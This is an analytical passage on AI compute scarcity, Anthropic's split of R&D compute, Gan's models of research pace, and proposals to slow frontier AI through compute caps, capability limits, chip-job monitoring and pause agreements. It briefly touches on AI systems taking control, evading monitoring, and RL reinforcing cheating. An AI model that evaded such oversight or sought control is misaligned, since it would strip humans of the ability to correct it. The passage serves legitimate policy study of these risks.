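By these estimates, the world still had enough capacity for general questions and ordinary coding agents. For agents reading very long inputs, capacity fell short if demand was above 500 million tokens a second, which is near the bottom of the range. But the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold a year if both trends hold. For ordinary coding agents, demand would then exceed supply in less than five months if it started at 4 billion tokens a second, or in just over three years if it started at 200 million.

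The tenfold figure is weak evidence about demand for the best models. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and small, cheap ones may account for most of the growth. Prices also changed during the period, and lower prices encourage more use. The supply estimate assumes that all the Nvidia chips it counts serve customers, but it leaves out the other 60% of the world's compute. Capacity for agents has since grown 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is faster than Epoch AI assumed in May, but less than half of tenfold.

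Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it is short of compute. It has cut customers' usage quotas during peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, and by the third quarter it was paying extra for short-term compute. Moving use away from the peak helps because a company needs enough chips to serve customers at its busiest hour. At quieter times it can use the same chips for other work, such as generating attempts for RL.

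Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models. Companies would reserve those models for valuable work such as coding, and most people would use smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Scarcity also raises the cost of research, because it increases what each chip used for an experiment could have earned from customers. Yet Anthropic kept more than half its compute for R&D in the first half of 2026, while its sales were growing rapidly. So far, strong demand seems to have done more to fund research than to displace it.

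### The shares Anthropic has published

In September 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown of its R&D compute for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of that compute and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If R&D took two thirds of the company's total compute, they used about 4% and 8% of the total.

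If the 12% counts the compute that research agents run on, it also roughly measures how far AI labour has replaced human labour. In Greenblatt's formula, a company whose agents did all the research would spend 55% of its research compute on running them, far more than Anthropic's 12%. Agents might still do a larger share of the work than 12% suggests, since writing the code for an experiment usually takes much less compute than running it.

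One week of data from one company is weak evidence about the trend, and a large training run could change the shares for months. Anthropic also expects the shares to change if developers agree to slow down. The company plans to let outside evaluators check these measurements from inside. Regular figures, checked this way, would also help settle whether growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, as Tadepalli claims.

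### How the split affects the pace

Several economic models from late 2026 connect a developer's division of compute to its rate of progress. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same equation in three of them. In the version by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it is

pace of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε,

where K is the developer's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research, meaning research and training that make models more capable. F is capability, on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. φ(F) is the productivity of research at a given capability, and it rises tenfold along the scale because better models help with research. The elasticity ε sets how much extra compute helps.

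Gan sets the elasticity, ε, at one half. The pace is then proportional to the square root of research compute, so a company that cuts this compute to a quarter halves its pace. This value is an assumption; nobody has measured the elasticity inside a leading company, and the true value could be much higher or lower. Greenblatt's formula gives research compute a similar exponent, 0.45, when the amount of labour stays fixed. If AI agents do most of the work and run on the same chips, the elasticity should be closer to 1.

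In this equation, the pace of progress depends on how much compute a company uses for research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, it depends on how fast compute grows. If compute stopped growing, progress would fade in their model, but in Gan's it would continue and speed up as AI models became more helpful. A single cut in research compute has a lasting effect on the pace in Gan's model, while in Whitfill and colleagues' model the developer falls behind but then returns to its old pace.

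Halving the pace does not double the time to reach a milestone, because total compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that a company using half its compute for capability research goes from 0 to 1 on the scale in 18 months. The time T, in months, at any other constant share is then given by

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5 ÷ x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

With a share of 25%, T is 22.1 months, only about four months longer. The table shows the effect of cutting the share from 50% to 12.5% for different elasticities.

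| Elasticity | Pace just after the cut | Time from 0 to 1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71% of the old pace | 23 months | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 50% | 27 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 25% | 29 months | 11 months |

The delay varies much less than the immediate loss of pace. It cannot exceed 12 months, whatever the elasticity, because compute quadruples in a year. After 12 months at a quarter of its old share, the company has as much research compute as it had at the start, and could follow its original path a year late. If total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the limit would be about 18 months. Cutting the research share therefore delays progress longer when scarce chips slow the growth of compute.

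The same arithmetic applies to a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company that stops capability research for a year can then make the progress it would have made anyway with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. It could use the rest for safety research or for customers. Among policies of this kind that meet the paper's limits on risk and delay, the one that loses the least value has the company spend 7.5 months on safety research alone, and customers lose about 4% of the value of its services over five years. That result depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody knows.

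### Limits on research compute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, to gain time for safety research before AI systems can improve themselves without effective human oversight. Anthropic published its measurements a few days later and described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can see chips more easily than new ideas or better algorithms, because chips involve large purchases and are kept in known buildings.

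*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for pacing AI by moving compute from capability research to other uses. Each company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and whether the results feed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs. The company would then convert compute from different chips to a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify before any compute was moved. Larsen and Dean illustrate the proposal with an invented company.

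| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capability research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, mainly safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer use that also supplies training data, which counts towards the limit on capability research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use that time to agree on more lasting rules.

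A one-year delay is plausible, but it is close to the longest that such a cap could cause while compute grows fourfold annually. Cutting research's share from about 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. In Gan's model with an elasticity of one half, this adds about nine months to an 18-month path, and with any elasticity it adds at most about 13 months. The delay would be longer if shortages slowed the growth of compute. The agreement between the two estimates is weak support, because Gan takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project.

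A company could weaken the cap's effect in two ways. Its researchers would drop their least useful experiments first, so the loss to research might be smaller than the cut in compute suggests. The company could also use the revenue from serving more customers to buy more chips. If its total compute became 1.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been, a fixed 15% share would allow 1.5 times as much research compute. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would prevent this, but it would be a smaller share of the company's total each year, and companies would probably resist it more.

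Classifying the work is also difficult. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capability research, and they count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This broad rule closes an obvious loophole but could discourage useful safety work. RL attempts and answers to customers also look much alike to anyone monitoring the chips, so the logs have to record where the output goes.

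Physical restrictions might make cheating harder. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the fast network links between server racks with slow ones, so that the chips can still run models but can't easily train one together. Sending one full set of parameter updates for a one-terabyte model takes 2.5 seconds over the fast links, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, but almost three hours at 100 megabytes a second and about four months at 100 kilobytes a second. Even the slowest of these links could carry thousands of tokens of text a second, so agents could still do research on such a system, though they would need other chips for large training experiments.

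The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had earlier considered setting minimum shares of compute for uses other than capability research. In its example, as Gan describes it, customers would get at least 70% and published safety research at least 25%, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. By Gan's formula, the 18-month path would then take about 33 months. The group thought a well-run cap on each company's risk would be better, since a company could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But risk estimates are subjective, and a government could abuse them or get them wrong, while a rule about compute shares is cruder but easier to check.

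People also disagree about when to use the limits. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a complete pause would not give society the most time at the levels of capability where it most needs to adapt. The post recommends several layers of adjustable limits on R&D compute and a tax on deploying very capable models. Gan's model partly supports the concern about timing. In its 18-month path, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway up the scale and only three to cover the rest, so a month's delay near the end postpones much larger changes than an earlier one.

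### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit what models can do. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and is lower when a model predicts text better. A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each limit is raised, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

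A capability limit has an advantage over a compute cap because it applies however the developer improves a model, provided that the measurement captures the improvement. A compute cap does not restrict better methods, which can keep improving a model after its developer's compute stops growing.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that pre-training loss leaves out too much. It does not depend on RL, so a developer could stay below a loss limit and still use RL to make its models more capable. He warned that such a limit would push developers toward RL, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). One reason for concern is that RL can reinforce cheating.

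GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points in capability, which supports his first point. Kaplan also argues that developers could change the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels, as oaoage explains.

Pachocki could answer that he never proposed loss as the only measurement. Kaplan wants to combine loss with measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, so their positions are closer than they seem. But every added measure needs its own limit, and benchmarks can become too easy or too familiar to developers. A cap on research compute avoids the problem Kaplan raises, because pre-training and RL both count towards it.

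Rules that set a threshold for the compute used to train one model have a similar weakness. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in inference could undermine these thresholds. A model below the threshold might match a larger one by reasoning for longer. Repeated distillation could also improve a developer's models without any single very large training run.

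### Rivals that do not slow down

A company that restrains itself may let a competitor take the lead. In Gan's model of three racing companies, each one gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. They finish in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. By Gan's formula, that slower pace would mean using less than 0.1% of compute for capability research, nearly halting it. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

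These results assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half their compute into research, and left out the revenue they earn from customers in the meantime. The model is a reason to prefer common rules to individual pledges, but the 69-month figure is not a forecast.

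Existing agreements don't set a common rule on speed. In September 2026, five leading developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and lets each company choose how much of its compute goes to research. In *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, The Information doubted in October that developers would easily agree on how to slow down together. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's second essay on the subject includes a legal speed limit among its principles for legislation.

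A national law would still leave foreign developers free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up and takes 12 months to draw level. On those assumptions, the leading country could delay for several months and still be ahead, but a full-year halt would use up its lead.

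An agreement between the two countries would remove this problem only while each could detect the other's secret restart and respond in time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. The exact timing depends on assumed costs and payoffs, but a pause that leaves chip production unrestricted should get harder to enforce the longer it lasts.
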